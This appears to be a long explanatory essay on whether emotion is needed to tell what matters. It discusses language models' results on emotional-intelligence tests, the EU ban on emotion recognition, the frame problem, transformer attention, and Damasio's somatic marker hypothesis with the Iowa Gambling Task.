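| GECo Regulation | Choose how to think about a setback at work | Research on helpful and harmful coping | 56% | 86% |
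| GECo Management | Choose how to deal with an upset colleague or client | Conflict-management theory | 45% | 75% |

In one STEU item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and test-takers choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The correct answer, relief, follows from appraisal theory. The change is good for Alfonso, which rules out regret and sadness, and it has already happened, which rules out hope. Relief fits better than joy because something bad has ended, whereas joy goes with gaining something good.

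Some of the models' lead over people may come from people being honest about how they would behave. On the two GECo tests, people had to say what they would think or do, while Schlegel and colleagues describe the models' task as choosing the correct option. Someone can know that it is wise to accept criticism from her boss and still admit that she would brood over it. The models' lead is largest on these two tests, at 30 percentage points each, and smallest on the two tests of what someone feels, at 18 points each.

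The models may also have seen the questions before. The complete item lists for the STEM, STEU and GEMOK-Blends are publicly available, so they could easily have been in the training data. The GECo Regulation items are under copyright, yet the models scored 86% on them, slightly more than on any of the public tests. Copyrighted text can still end up in training data, but this score makes it unlikely that memorised answers explain the whole result.

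ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, after working through the originals and receiving the right answers to the questions it had missed. Human raters found that 88% of the new scenarios did not closely resemble any of the originals. When 467 people took both versions, they got 62% right on the original tests and 63% on the new ones. Scores on some tests differed much more: on the short form of the STEM, people scored 69% on the original and 93% on ChatGPT-4's version. Even so, a program that had only memorised answers could not have produced usable new questions.

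The answer keys limit what a high score can mean. The answer that Alfonso feels relieved comes from a theory rather than a real person's report, and a test-taker gets the point for agreeing with the theory. Language models have presumably read much about appraisal theory and conflict management, along with many novels and advice columns that reflect the same common sense. Their scores show that they know what people in a culture, and its psychologists, expect someone to feel. This knowledge is useful, and on these tests they show more of it than the average student. It may fail when someone's reaction is unusual, perhaps because he was secretly fond of the supervisor.

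### Harder tests in 2026

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models from 2025 on 480 items written by experts, in Chinese and English. The items include emotions that people express openly and emotions that they hide. In English, GPT-5 recognised 60% of the open emotions and 32% of the hidden ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for hidden emotions, at 38%.

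In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without explaining why, and the junior asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models answered that the junior feels wronged, but the correct answer in the key is that he is dissatisfied and resisting. These answers are fairly close, and a person could feel both. GPT-5 also did far better on hidden emotions in Chinese, at 58%, than in English. It is unlikely to be worse at English than at Chinese, so part of the drop may come from how the items and labels work in English.

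Lv and colleagues also compared the models' replies in emotional conversations. GPT-5 was among the best at recognising emotion but came eighth of nine in English conversation and last in Chinese. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, recognised fewer emotions than GPT-5 but came first in English. GPT-5's usual fault was to acknowledge the emotion briefly and then offer a list of possible solutions.

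In those recognition tests, an expert's answer key still determines which answers are correct. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) instead used people's reports of their own emotions. Eleven Americans held 200 conversations with chatbots on topics such as money, friends and politics. As they talked, they marked each change in their emotions, choosing from 20 words such as "nervous" and "jittery". Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read each conversation turn by turn and predicted those marks.

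Lubrano and colleagues tested eleven models on predicting which emotions a person had marked, and all did poorly. They used the F1 score, which is 1 when a model predicts all of those emotions and no others. Ten models scored between 0.13 and 0.14, and the other scored 0.11. Choosing "jittery" when the person chose "nervous" counts as a miss, but even with partial credit for near misses, the best model reached only 0.28. A stranger reading the same transcripts might also struggle, since people often leave their emotions out of what they type.

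The models were much better at describing what the chatbot had done in a conversation, agreeing with the participants at least 83% of the time. Predicting what the person wanted was harder. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the eleven models, picked the participant's preferred reply from a pair 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five models' rankings of the replies had a slight negative correlation with the participants' preferences.

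### Answering a question and noticing what matters

Most of these tests don't require the model to work out which facts matter. The item about Alfonso contains only one fact, the one needed to answer it. In a real office, news of the supervisor's departure might come at the bottom of an email about parking, while Alfonso is using an AI assistant to finish a report. Nobody asks the assistant how he feels, so it would have to notice that his messages had changed, connect this with the email and decide whether it mattered to the report. The right decision might well be to say nothing. An assistant could get full marks on the STEU and still fail at each of these steps.

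Open conversation comes closer to testing that ability. In one of Lv and colleagues' scenarios, a woman cooks a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband comes home late without a gift. She mentions that he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, a model from ByteDance, picked out that detail and said it hurt that he could remember a colleague's occasion but not her most important day. GPT-5 moved on to communication techniques. So a language model can sometimes find the telling detail without a question that points to it. However, the woman had already chosen what to mention, and a few sentences contain far less to search through than a working day.

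Six language models, none with a body, outscored people at judging the emotional meaning of described situations. These results count against the strongest reading of step 3 of the argument, that nothing without affect and sensation can tell what matters as well as people can. A defender of step 3 can reply that people with bodies had already sensed and selected what mattered when they wrote the training text and the questions, and the tests so far can't rule that out.

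The models' failures do not prove step 3 either. Neither GPT-5 nor Kimi K2 has a body, yet one trailed in English conversation and the other led, so something else must explain the difference. Lv and colleagues point to how developers train models to respond to users. Better training might therefore also close part of the gap between models and people.

### The European ban

The European Union has restricted emotion recognition partly because of doubts about the science. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and appears to leave out inferences about intentions. A music school in the EU that used Picard's piano tutor to detect frustration in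 pupils' faces would probably break the law.

Recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory text, gives "limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability" as scientific reasons for the prohibition, as quoted in Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025). Barrett and colleagues described the main shortcomings of the research on faces in almost the same words in 2019. The European Commission's *Recital 44* also cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and pupils. More accurate software would not remove that objection and might strengthen it.

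Emotion recognition outside the ban counts as high-risk, which brings additional legal duties. Amendments in force since July postpone these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

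## Emotion as a way of picking out what is relevant

An assistant that has to spot the one important line in an email about parking faces the frame problem, which artificial intelligence researchers ran into in the 1960s. It began as a technical puzzle in logic, and philosophers later found behind it the much larger question of how anyone picks out what is relevant.

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the original problem in 1969. They wanted programs to reason about actions in formal logic, where a program can conclude only what follows from the statements it holds. The philosopher William Seager points out in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism* that when a program plans to phone someone, logic alone does not rule out that dialling the number changes it. The program therefore needs an extra statement, called a frame axiom, that the number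 stays the same. Most actions leave most facts unchanged, so a robot with 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts about its surroundings could need nearly 100,000 of these axioms.

Logicians have since dealt with this version, mainly by using a default rule that things stay as they are unless an action changes them. But someone still has to tell the program what each action changes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor mocked the rule by calling every particle a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator was on, so that plugging in the refrigerator changed every particle in the universe. Hayes replied that AI researchers were looking for a notation and that Fodor had missed the point. Seager thinks Fodor's joke still raises a serious question, because someone has to fill in the notation before a robot can use it, and a robot with general intelligence would have to cope in any setting.

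### The robot and the bomb

*Cognitive Wheels* (Dennett, 1984) illustrates the larger problem with a story about three robots, each of which has to rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The first robot pulls out the wagon that the battery is on. The bomb is on the wagon too, and the robot has that information but doesn't work out that pulling the wagon will also bring out the bomb.

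The designers program the next robot to deduce the side effects of a plan before acting. It proves that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off as it is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn. The designers then build a robot that labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. This robot sits outside the room, adding thousands of implications to the list of things it must ignore, until the bomb explodes.

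The last robot fails because it has to derive each implication before it can label it irrelevant, so ignoring an implication takes as long as considering it. More speed only partly solves this. A robot that knew a million facts and checked each in a thousandth of a second would need about 17 minutes to check them all. But facts often matter only in combination, as the wagon and the bomb do, and checking every pair at the same speed would take almost 16 years.

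Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, explains why rules of thumb only postpone the problem of deciding what is relevant. A robot with many rules has to find the one that suits its situation, and a further rule for choosing among them raises the same question again. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave the example of a program that examines a picture. To identify two dots as eyes, it must already have recognised a face. To look for a face, it must have recognised the kind of scene in which people appear, and so on to ever broader contexts. A robot could stop this regress by applying the same few rules everywhere, but it would then skip important facts as readily as trivial ones.

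People face the problem too. Dennett gives the example of making a midnight snack, which depends on knowing that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives and that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle. Hardly anyone thinks about these facts, yet people would act differently if one of them changed. People do sometimes fail to think of a relevant fact, as in a case Seager takes from the Darwin Awards, a website that collects foolish deaths. A worker was filling a petrol tanker with water to force out flammable vapour. It was too dark to see the water level, so he lit a cigarette lighter. He presumably knew what he needed to know but didn't think of it in time.

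### How emotion might do the selecting

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, suggested in 1967 that emotions act as interrupts. A system that pursues one goal at a time needs some way to drop it when something more urgent comes up. Fear, for example, makes an airline passenger stop reading and attend to the smell of smoke. The philosopher Madeleine Ransom says in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem* that Simon's proposal did not address the frame problem directly. The proposal leaves open how the passenger's mind picked out the smoke as urgent.

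Ronald de Sousa, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argued in his 1987 book *The Rationality of Emotion* that logic can show what follows from a belief but not which beliefs to think about. He held that emotions guide that choice by controlling salience, which is how strongly something stands out. The frightened passenger notices the smell and the nearest exit rather than her crossword, so she draws conclusions about fire. In an interview with the same title as the book (de Sousa and Price, 2018), he said that emotions narrow attention to the factors most likely to be relevant, which people have "learned" both through evolution and in their own lives.

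Much of this learning happens in what de Sousa calls paradigm scenarios, where small children learn which emotions go with which kinds of situation. Stories and art later refine these associations. Seager's example is a pilot who feels terror at a red light on the instrument panel. This fear is learned, but after training it comes as quickly as if it were innate.

De Sousa also thought that emotions temporarily imitate the encapsulation of perception. A process is encapsulated if what the person knows doesn't affect it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. If fear similarly shuts out most of what a person knows, the person has much less to search through.

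Dylan Evans, another philosopher, proposed a narrower version called the search hypothesis. He thought the term "frame problem" had confused the discussion, and asked instead how people know when to stop listing the consequences of an action. He pictured a decision as a tree whose first branches are the possible actions. Each action branches into its consequences, which have consequences of their own. With ten branches at every point, the sixth level has a million. A decision-maker therefore needs a strategy for choosing which branch to explore next, and a test for when to accept or abandon it.

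Evans proposes that emotions provide both. The passenger might consider saying nothing, to avoid embarrassment. She imagines the smoke getting thicker, feels dread, and stops considering that option. She then imagines pressing the call button, feels relieved, and presses it. Her dread and relief are the test, much like the somatic markers in Damasio's theory, which are learned bodily signals that tag options as good or bad.

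The strategy is harder to explain. Ransom suggests that people might explore the most emotionally striking option first, but points out that an option would then have to evoke emotion before the person considered its consequences. That is possible only for options whose consequences the person has already experienced or thought through.

Yaniv Hanoch, a psychologist, accepted the basic idea but doubted that a single search theory could cover every emotion. His doubt seems reasonable, since fear often shortens a search while curiosity prolongs it. He also suggested that "the search hypothesis of feeling" might be a better name. If feeling here means conscious experience, the name matters for machines, because a program that scored each branch as good or bad without feeling anything would not be doing what people do, although it might abandon the same branches.

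Seager extends de Sousa's proposal by making value part of perception. On his account, the red light already looks dangerous to the pilot, who does not have to work out the danger from a neutral sight. Seager calls such qualities axiological properties and compares them to colours, which some philosophers think the mind adds to its picture of the world. They still correspond to something real, which the psychologist James Gibson called affordances, meaning what the surroundings offer an animal, for good or ill. Firm ground, for example, affords walking. Evolution keeps the perceived values roughly in line with the affordances, because animals that find dangerous things attractive tend to die.

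If Seager is right, people rarely need to search for what is relevant, because it already stands out in what they see. He acknowledges that nobody can yet explain how the brain makes it stand out. He also calls it a big assumption that emotions direct attention to what is really relevant.

### Ransom's objection

Ransom thinks these proposals conflate two problems that Wheeler had distinguished. The intracontext problem is how someone who knows what situation she is in decides which actions and facts to consider. The intercontext problem is how she knows what situation she is in. Ransom compares this second problem to that of a mathematics student who has memorised many formulas but must still recognise when a real-life situation calls for one. A shopper in a supermarket has good reason to think about the lack of milk in her fridge, but if an earthquake starts, the milk is no longer relevant.

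Her argument that emotions cannot solve the intercontext problem has four steps.

1. To identify a context by emotion, people would have to pay attention to whatever in their surroundings strikes them as good or bad.
2. Most things are not good or bad in every context. A knife is a useful tool when someone is making supper and a threat in other circumstances. The prospect of a test feels quite different to a student who has studied and one who hasn't.
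3. Which emotion a thing arouses therefore depends on the context.
4. So people must recognise the context before they can have the appropriate emotion.

She adds Darwin's observation that soup in a man's beard is disgusting, although neither soup nor beards usually are. One could not predict that reaction from a list of good and bad objects, however long.

Ransom also rejects the weaker claim that emotions help identify the context. Emotions would need some other mechanism to determine the context, and she argues that this mechanism "would be doing all the work".

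Ransom then considers a possible exception. A rabbit that sees a hawk swooping towards it runs away, whatever it was doing before. Its fear seems to make it run without it first having to determine the context. She replies that very few things are so consistently bad for humans. She also regards the rabbit's flight as something like a reflex, whereas the frame problem concerns responding flexibly to changing circumstances.

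Ransom allows emotions a modest role once the context is known, as one kind of shortcut among many. They do not fully determine which options come to mind. Most people never consider taking a private helicopter to work because they can't afford it, not because they dislike the idea. Many decisions arouse too little emotion to rule out any options. Emotions also seem to help little in working out what to believe, as opposed to what to do. And people often act against their emotions, as when they watch horror films or give up cigarettes. Ransom concludes that emotions are unlikely to help much in building machines with general intelligence.

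### Testing the objection on smoke

The smell of smoke seems to support Ransom. It is pleasant at a campfire and alarming in an aircraft cabin, so the passenger's fear depends on knowing that she is in an aircraft. But she did not have to work out where she was from the smell, because she had known since she boarded. Dreyfus, drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, argued more generally that people are always in some context already and never have to identify one from nothing.

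The passenger has to notice that the context has changed from an ordinary flight to a possible emergency. Fear can help by making her stop reading and look for more evidence, such as haze or a crew member hurrying down the aisle. Ransom is right that this fear relies on knowledge of the context. But that doesn't show that the mechanism behind this knowledge is enough to pick out what is relevant, because she can know that she is on a flight without knowing that something has gone wrong with it.

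The rabbit's case also suggests that taking some context into account can require little computation. In Ransom's description the hawk is swooping towards the rabbit, so the trigger is more specific than the presence of a hawk. A fairly simple mechanism could detect a rapidly growing shape without any wider understanding of the situation. Human fear might likewise start from a few rough cues, such as darkness or a stranger's approach, and then direct attention to the details that show what is happening.

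Seager's account suggests a different answer to the knife example. Perhaps people respond emotionally to whole scenes, so that a knife in the hand of an advancing stranger looks threatening and the same knife beside a chopping board does not. Ransom could reply that something must first group the knife, the hand and the stranger and leave out the wallpaper, which would move the problem from emotion to perception without solving it.

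The philosopher Raamy Majeed gives the most detailed reply in *Does Modularity Undermine the Pro-Emotion Consensus?*, where he rejects the assumption that an emotion cannot be both quick and intelligent. An emotional system can ignore what a person knows at a given moment and still learn over her lifetime. Understanding speech may work similarly, since people interpret familiar words automatically, using a vocabulary that grows over the years. The passenger's fear can therefore be as fast as the rabbit's, even though evolution could not have prepared her for smoke in an aircraft.

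Majeed also suggests, as speculation, how quick emotions might take context into account. Several fast circuits in the brain may compete to produce a response, and some of them may involve the hippocampus, which stores information about context. If so, part of the mechanism that recognises context would belong to the emotional system, and Ransom could not treat it as a separate mechanism that has to finish first. Majeed concedes that quick, learned emotions cannot help with new problems, which require slower emotional responses that draw on everything the person knows. This concession is significant because the larger claim is about acting well in an open-ended world.

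Majeed's companion paper, *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, corrects de Sousa's account of how emotions select what is relevant. Encapsulation limits how much stored knowledge a system consults, but doesn't determine which incoming sights and sounds matter. Valence determines that, since whatever seems good or bad draws people's attention. Encapsulation mainly prevents other thoughts from overriding the selection. Majeed imagines someone in a dark alley who wants to admire a streetlamp's reflection on the wet pavement. An unfamiliar noise frightens her, and her attention goes to the noise despite her intention. The same resistance to other thoughts can make people irrational, as when someone keeps fearing a neighbour's dog that she judges to be harmless.

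These replies make it plausible that emotion helps people notice that a situation has changed, as well as choose within a familiar one. That supports step 2 of the larger argument, that humans and animals rely heavily on affect to tell what matters. It doesn't support step 3, that nothing else can do this equally well. If Ransom is right that something besides emotion identifies the context, a machine might be able to have it without having emotions. But neither she nor her critics have described it well enough for an engineer to build it.

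### What language models change

Language models have a way of weighting information by relevance that uses neither emotions nor a list of rules. Engineers call it attention, and it is the central part of the transformer, the dominant design for these models. The formula is:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The model represents each word, or fragment of a word, as a list of numbers. From this list it calculates three others, called the query, the key and the value. The query represents the kind of information that would help to interpret the word, the key represents the kind the word can provide to others, and the value is the information it passes on. Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row for each word.

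QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying corresponding entries and adding up the results. A high total means a good match. The model then divides each total by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, because longer keys would otherwise tend to produce more extreme totals. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each result and divides by the sum of these powers, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The model uses these weights to average the values. In a chatbot, each word can draw only on itself and earlier words.

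Suppose the text is "cabin smoke" and each key has four entries, so √d is 2. The query for "smoke" is (2, 1, 0, 1), the key for "cabin" is (2, 1, 3, 1) and the key for "smoke" is (1, 0, 2, 0).

| Word | Query × key | Divided by √d | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cabin | 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.88 |
| smoke | 2 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.12 |

If the value for "cabin" is (1, 0) and the value for "smoke" is (0, 1), the weighted average is (0.88, 0.12). If "campfire" replaces "cabin", with the same key but a value of (−1, 0), the average becomes (−0.88, 0.12). The word "smoke" then has different numbers in the two texts, so the model can predict "emergency" after the first and "marshmallows" after the second. Real models use much longer lists of numbers and repeat the calculation through many layers.

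The model learns to treat cabins as relevant to smoke without anyone specifying the link. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts how the model calculates queries, keys and values so that it predicts the next word more accurately.

Attention compares every word in a text with every other word, and this kind of exhaustive comparison is what defeated Dennett's robots. A text of 1,000 words requires about half a million comparisons each time the model calculates attention. This is feasible because each comparison is a short piece of arithmetic rather than a proof, and computer chips do many at once. The model also doesn't have to search its general knowledge fact by fact, because that knowledge is spread across the numbers set in training, which the model uses whatever the question.

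Attention also weakens Dreyfus's regress argument. A model that applies attention to patches of a picture can raise the probability of "eyes" and "face" together, layer by layer, without having to identify either one first.

### Solved, avoided or inherited?

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tried to test for the frame problem directly. The 13 set-ups included four commercial models, among them OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and several small open ones. Each model played a city guide and received ten facts, including that an apartment building might collapse at any moment, that a shopping mall was giving away ice cream and that mimosa was in bloom. A visitor wanted to go to the library, and the model had to say which facts could affect the route. The visitor then asked to go on to a museum by train, which made a fact about train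 delays important.

Several commercial models scored consistently high over five attempts, while the open models' scores varied. Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring the abilities needed to respond to the problem. The added train journey makes this a better test than a simple sorting exercise, because it makes a fact relevant that the model could otherwise have ignored. But the visitor announces the change, and the model has only ten facts to consider, few enough that even Dennett's last robot could probably have labelled them all in time.

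Other results from 2025 look more like the original problem in logic. In *ProRAC* (2025), a language model works out how each action in a sequence changes the state of the world. Some of the model's errors concerned facts that an action leaves unchanged (the original frame problem). Others concerned an action's indirect effects (the ramification problem) or the conditions it requires (the qualification problem). In Dennett's story, the corresponding mistakes would be forgetting that the battery is still on the wagon, overlooking that the bomb moves with the wagon, and failing to check whether the wagon is chained to the floor.

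The method worked best with DeepSeek-V3. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, it sometimes did worse than ordinary prompting. Much stronger models have since come out and may make fewer of these errors. Still, the results show that a model can have the relevant facts in its text and reason badly about them, so attention alone does not solve the problem.

Language models arguably also partly avoid the problem. Wheeler wrote in 2008 that AI researchers had mostly avoided it by working in restricted worlds, where the designer could list in advance everything that might matter. A prompt can be a small world like this, because its writer has usually selected the facts and made the context clear, which Ransom considers the hardest part.

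The problem arises again when a model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a long task. It has to choose which files to open and decide when it has looked at enough. Fodor called knowing when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem". An agent may also lack the interrupts that Simon described. If a fire alarm goes off while it is reformatting a spreadsheet, it can respond only if a developer has arranged for the alarm to reach it. Better engineering might solve these problems, although some theorists maintain that no computation can determine what is relevant.

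A model learns its standard of relevance partly from people, who write about smoke in aircraft cabins because it frightens them. A defender of step 3 can therefore reply, as with the tests of emotional intelligence, that people had already done the selecting. The learned standard may work well in situations like those people have already described. It is most likely to fail in new kinds of situation, where, as Majeed concedes, people's quick emotions don't help either.

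## What brain injury shows about emotion and decisions

If emotions guide people towards what is relevant, a person who loses most of his emotion should make bad decisions even though he can still reason. Damasio believed he had found such a person in a patient he called Elliot. Picard and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, have drawn on cases like this to think about machines.

### Elliot

Elliot (E.V.R. in the early papers) was a successful accountant with a family. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe him as prudent and responsible until age 35, when surgeons removed a brain tumour. The operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower front part of the brain.

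Afterwards he was late and disorganised at work and lost his job. He lost his savings in an ill-judged business partnership, his marriage ended, and he couldn't keep any of the other jobs he found. Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, quote an early description of his days. He needed about two hours to get ready for work, and he spent some entire days shaving and washing his hair. To choose a restaurant, he compared seating plans and menus and drove to each place to see how busy it was, but he still couldn't decide.

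Yet his scores on tests of intelligence, memory, personality and social understanding were normal or better, and some people thought he was faking his problems. Damasio was most struck by how little emotion the man showed.

Damasio and his colleagues looked for the same lack in other patients with this damage by measuring their sweat responses. In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) reports that the patients responded normally to a loud noise or a deep breath but, unlike other people, had no response to pictures of mutilation or disaster. Having to describe the pictures aloud somehow restored a normal response, so the patients had not lost it altogether. Linquist and Bartol think this exception deserved more attention.

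### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's explanation is that people normally decide with the help of somatic markers. Suppose a man once lost money in a business with a charming stranger. His ventromedial cortex stores a link between that type of situation and his body's bad state when he learned of the loss. Years later, another charming stranger proposes a partnership. The link sets off part of the old reaction, perhaps a tightening stomach, and his brain registers this as he considers accepting. Accepting therefore seems bad before he has worked out why.

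Damasio also describes an "as if" loop that bypasses the body. The brain areas that monitor the body take on the pattern a tight stomach would produce, but the stomach doesn't change. He suspects that people use this shortcut more often than the full bodily reaction. Markers can also influence a choice without the person noticing them.

Damasio argues that without markers, all the options look about equally good, and the person has to reason through the possible outcomes of each. This is slow and prone to error, like Elliot's search for a restaurant. But Damasio also links the same damage to random, impulsive choices, which are hard to reconcile with hours of indecision. Linquist and Bartol think this conflict arises partly because the hypothesis has many versions. They count 38, which differ in what stage of a decision markers affect, whether markers are necessary or only helpful, and whether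 they improve speed, accuracy or both. Bartol and Linquist (2015) found in *How do Somatic Markers Feature in Decision Making?* that other scientists have also read the hypothesis in different ways.

The stages matter most here because only some of them involve finding what is relevant. In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave Elliot a set of tests that happened to separate several of these stages.

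| Stage | What a marker might do | Evidence from Elliot |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a decision is needed | Interrupt other activity | No direct test |
| Generating options | Keep possible actions in mind | More options than comparison subjects |
| Thinking them through | Pick out relevant considerations and end the search | More consequences and more relevant steps than comparison subjects |
| Ranking | Mark options as good or bad and add up the marks | Normal level of moral reasoning |
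| Acting | Turn the choice into action | No direct test, but little motivation in daily life |

In one test, examiners asked Elliot how to persuade a friend to watch a different television programme. He suggested taking turns, using another set, sending the friend away and, if all else failed, getting rid of the television. In another, they asked what he would consider if a bank teller gave him too much money. In a third, he had to plan how to make friends in a new neighbourhood, and the examiners counted how many of his steps were relevant.

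Linquist and Bartol conclude that Elliot could generate options and think them through, so markers probably matter more for noticing that a decision is needed or for acting on it. In their example, a girl is scolded for chasing a ball into the road. The next time, the sight of the road alarms her, and she stops playing and looks for cars, but the alarm doesn't have to help her work out how to cross.

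Saver and Damasio instead thought Elliot's problem lay in choosing, because he was reluctant to answer the moral dilemmas and needed prompting. But nobody measured his hesitation, and an earlier paper by Damasio and Paul Eslinger had described him as answering such questions without hesitation. All this evidence comes from one man, and Linquist and Bartol knew of no attempt to repeat these tests with other patients.

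Elliot's relevance score is still hard to reconcile with the idea that people need emotion to pick out what is relevant to a problem. He may have scored well because the examiners had already described the problem to him. Eslinger and Damasio suggested in 1985 that real problems are harder because the facts come through different senses at different times, and a person has to put them together before seeing that there is a problem. Elliot could have listed the dangers of a bad business partner if someone had asked him to, but in life nobody asked. Language models that do well on written tests of emotional intelligence also have the problem described to them, as Elliot did in the laboratory.

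### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's group wanted a laboratory test that such patients would fail, and Antoine Bechara, a postdoctoral researcher in the group, devised one. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) describes a game with four decks of cards. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and tries to make as much profit as she can, turning over one card at a time from any deck. Every card in decks A and B pays $100, and every card in C and D pays $50. Some cards also carry a penalty. She doesn't know the penalties in advance, or that the game ends after 100 cards.

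Ten cards from deck A win $1,000 and lose $1,250, a net loss of $250. Ten cards from deck C win $500 and lose $250, a net gain of $250. Decks B and D have the same totals as A and C, but their losses come as one large penalty in every ten cards. A player who took all 100 cards from the bad decks, A and B, could expect to lose $2,500, more than the whole loan.

Bechara and colleagues tested 44 healthy people, nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain, and Elliot and six similar patients. The healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D. The nine with other brain damage did much the same. Elliot and the six similar patients kept going back to A and B. After a heavy loss they avoided that deck, but only for a few cards. Elliot repeated the game a month later, again 24 hours after that, and again six months later, but did no better. Five healthy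 players who repeated the game improved.

The researchers chose patients who already made bad decisions in life, so the study is good evidence that the game detects this problem. The results cannot show how often this kind of brain damage causes it.

Bechara and his colleagues then measured sweat responses during the game. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) compared seven patients with 12 healthy people. As the game went on, the healthy players began to sweat more in the four or five seconds before taking a card from a bad deck. The patients never developed this response, although they reacted normally after losing money.

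A year later, *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1997) made the boldest claim, that players' bodies seemed to respond to the difference between the decks before the players suspected it. The researchers stopped the game after 20 cards, and then every ten cards, to ask players what they knew and how they felt about it. Healthy players expressed a hunch about the decks by about card 50, but the researchers reported that their sweat responses and their move to the good decks had begun earlier.

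### What the players knew

Tiago Maia and James McClelland suspected that the players knew more than they had volunteered, because people asked a broad question such as "tell me all you know" often leave out things they are unsure of. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), they gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire. The second group rated each deck, estimated its average result, and said how much it paid, how often it carried a penalty and how large the penalties were.

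From these answers, the researchers can calculate what a player should expect from each deck. If she says that deck B pays $100 a card and that one card in ten costs her $1,250, her expected result is 100 − 0.1 × 1,250, or a loss of $25 a card. If her answers for deck D give a better result, she knows enough to choose it, even if she has never done the calculation.

Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks that had given that player the best results so far. The bad decks pay better early in the game, so a player who prefers them then is following the evidence she has.

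At every check, most players could identify one of their two best decks, and their answers showed this knowledge more reliably than their choices did. Only two players ever chose well and rated the decks correctly without being able to give supporting figures. One of them had been choosing more or less at random, and the other could explain in words what was wrong with the bad decks. The questionnaire might have taught people to pay attention to the penalties, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many good cards they took. With only 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

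The result shows that healthy people's play can be explained without an unconscious marker, but it does not prove that there isn't one. Maia and McClelland acknowledge that a player may be able to state a reason that did not influence her choice. They also point out that the 1997 data on choices made before any hunch were not statistically significant.

Bechara (2005) replied that several patients had worked out which decks were bad and still chose from them, so knowing the right answer was not enough to make them act on it. This argument is stronger than the one about timing because it holds even if healthy players know everything about the decks. But it doesn't identify what the patients lacked. Damage to any part of the brain that links knowledge to choice could have had the same effect, whether or not that part is involved in emotion.

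The meaning of the sweat responses is uncertain too. The bad decks in the original game also had the most variable results, so players may have been sweating at the uncertainty. Maia and McClelland recount that Tomb and colleagues tested this in 2002 with a version in which the good decks varied most. Players sweated more before choosing a good deck, but they still chose the good decks. Damasio's group replied that the sweat might reflect a bad bodily state in one game and a good one in the other. That is possible, but then players couldn't know from the sweat alone which deck to avoid, and the group had not found another bodily signal that distinguished good decks from bad.

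### The order of the cards

Another explanation of the patients' choices comes from the order of the penalties. The schedule in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives these running totals for someone who draws from a single deck:

| Deck | After eight cards | After ten cards |
|---|---|---|
| A | +$150 | −$250 |
| B | +$800 | −$250 |
| C | +$250 | +$250 |
| D | +$400 | +$250 |

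After eight cards, deck B looks like the best by a wide margin, but then the player draws a $1,250 penalty. To play well, a person has to give up a choice that had paid off every time before the penalty, which psychologists call reversal learning.

Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested patients with ventromedial damage on a simple reversal task. Maia and McClelland report that the patients learned the first rule normally but had trouble when it was reversed. In a later study, Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, changing nothing else. The patients then played about as well as healthy people.

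That is hard to reconcile with Bechara and colleagues' 1994 explanation that the patients are blind to the future, because the bad decks lose just as much money in the long run when the cards are in a different order. According to Linquist and Bartol, the patients also took no longer between cards than healthy people, although they should have taken longer if they had been unable to stop deliberating.

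Emotion may still play a part in reversal learning, however. When a deck that has always paid suddenly costs $1,250, the shock may make most people stop choosing it. In an earlier study by Edmund Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage in a nearby region could say that the rule had changed but kept following the old one. The patients who had the most trouble with reversal tasks also tended to have the most trouble in daily life.

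In a critical review in 2006, Barnaby Dunn, Tim Dalgleish and Andrew Lawrence suggested another possibility, that some patients don't care enough about losing to avoid it. They blamed much of the controversy on how loosely Damasio's group had stated the hypothesis. By then about 40 published studies had used the gambling task, many to look for bad decision-making in other groups of people.

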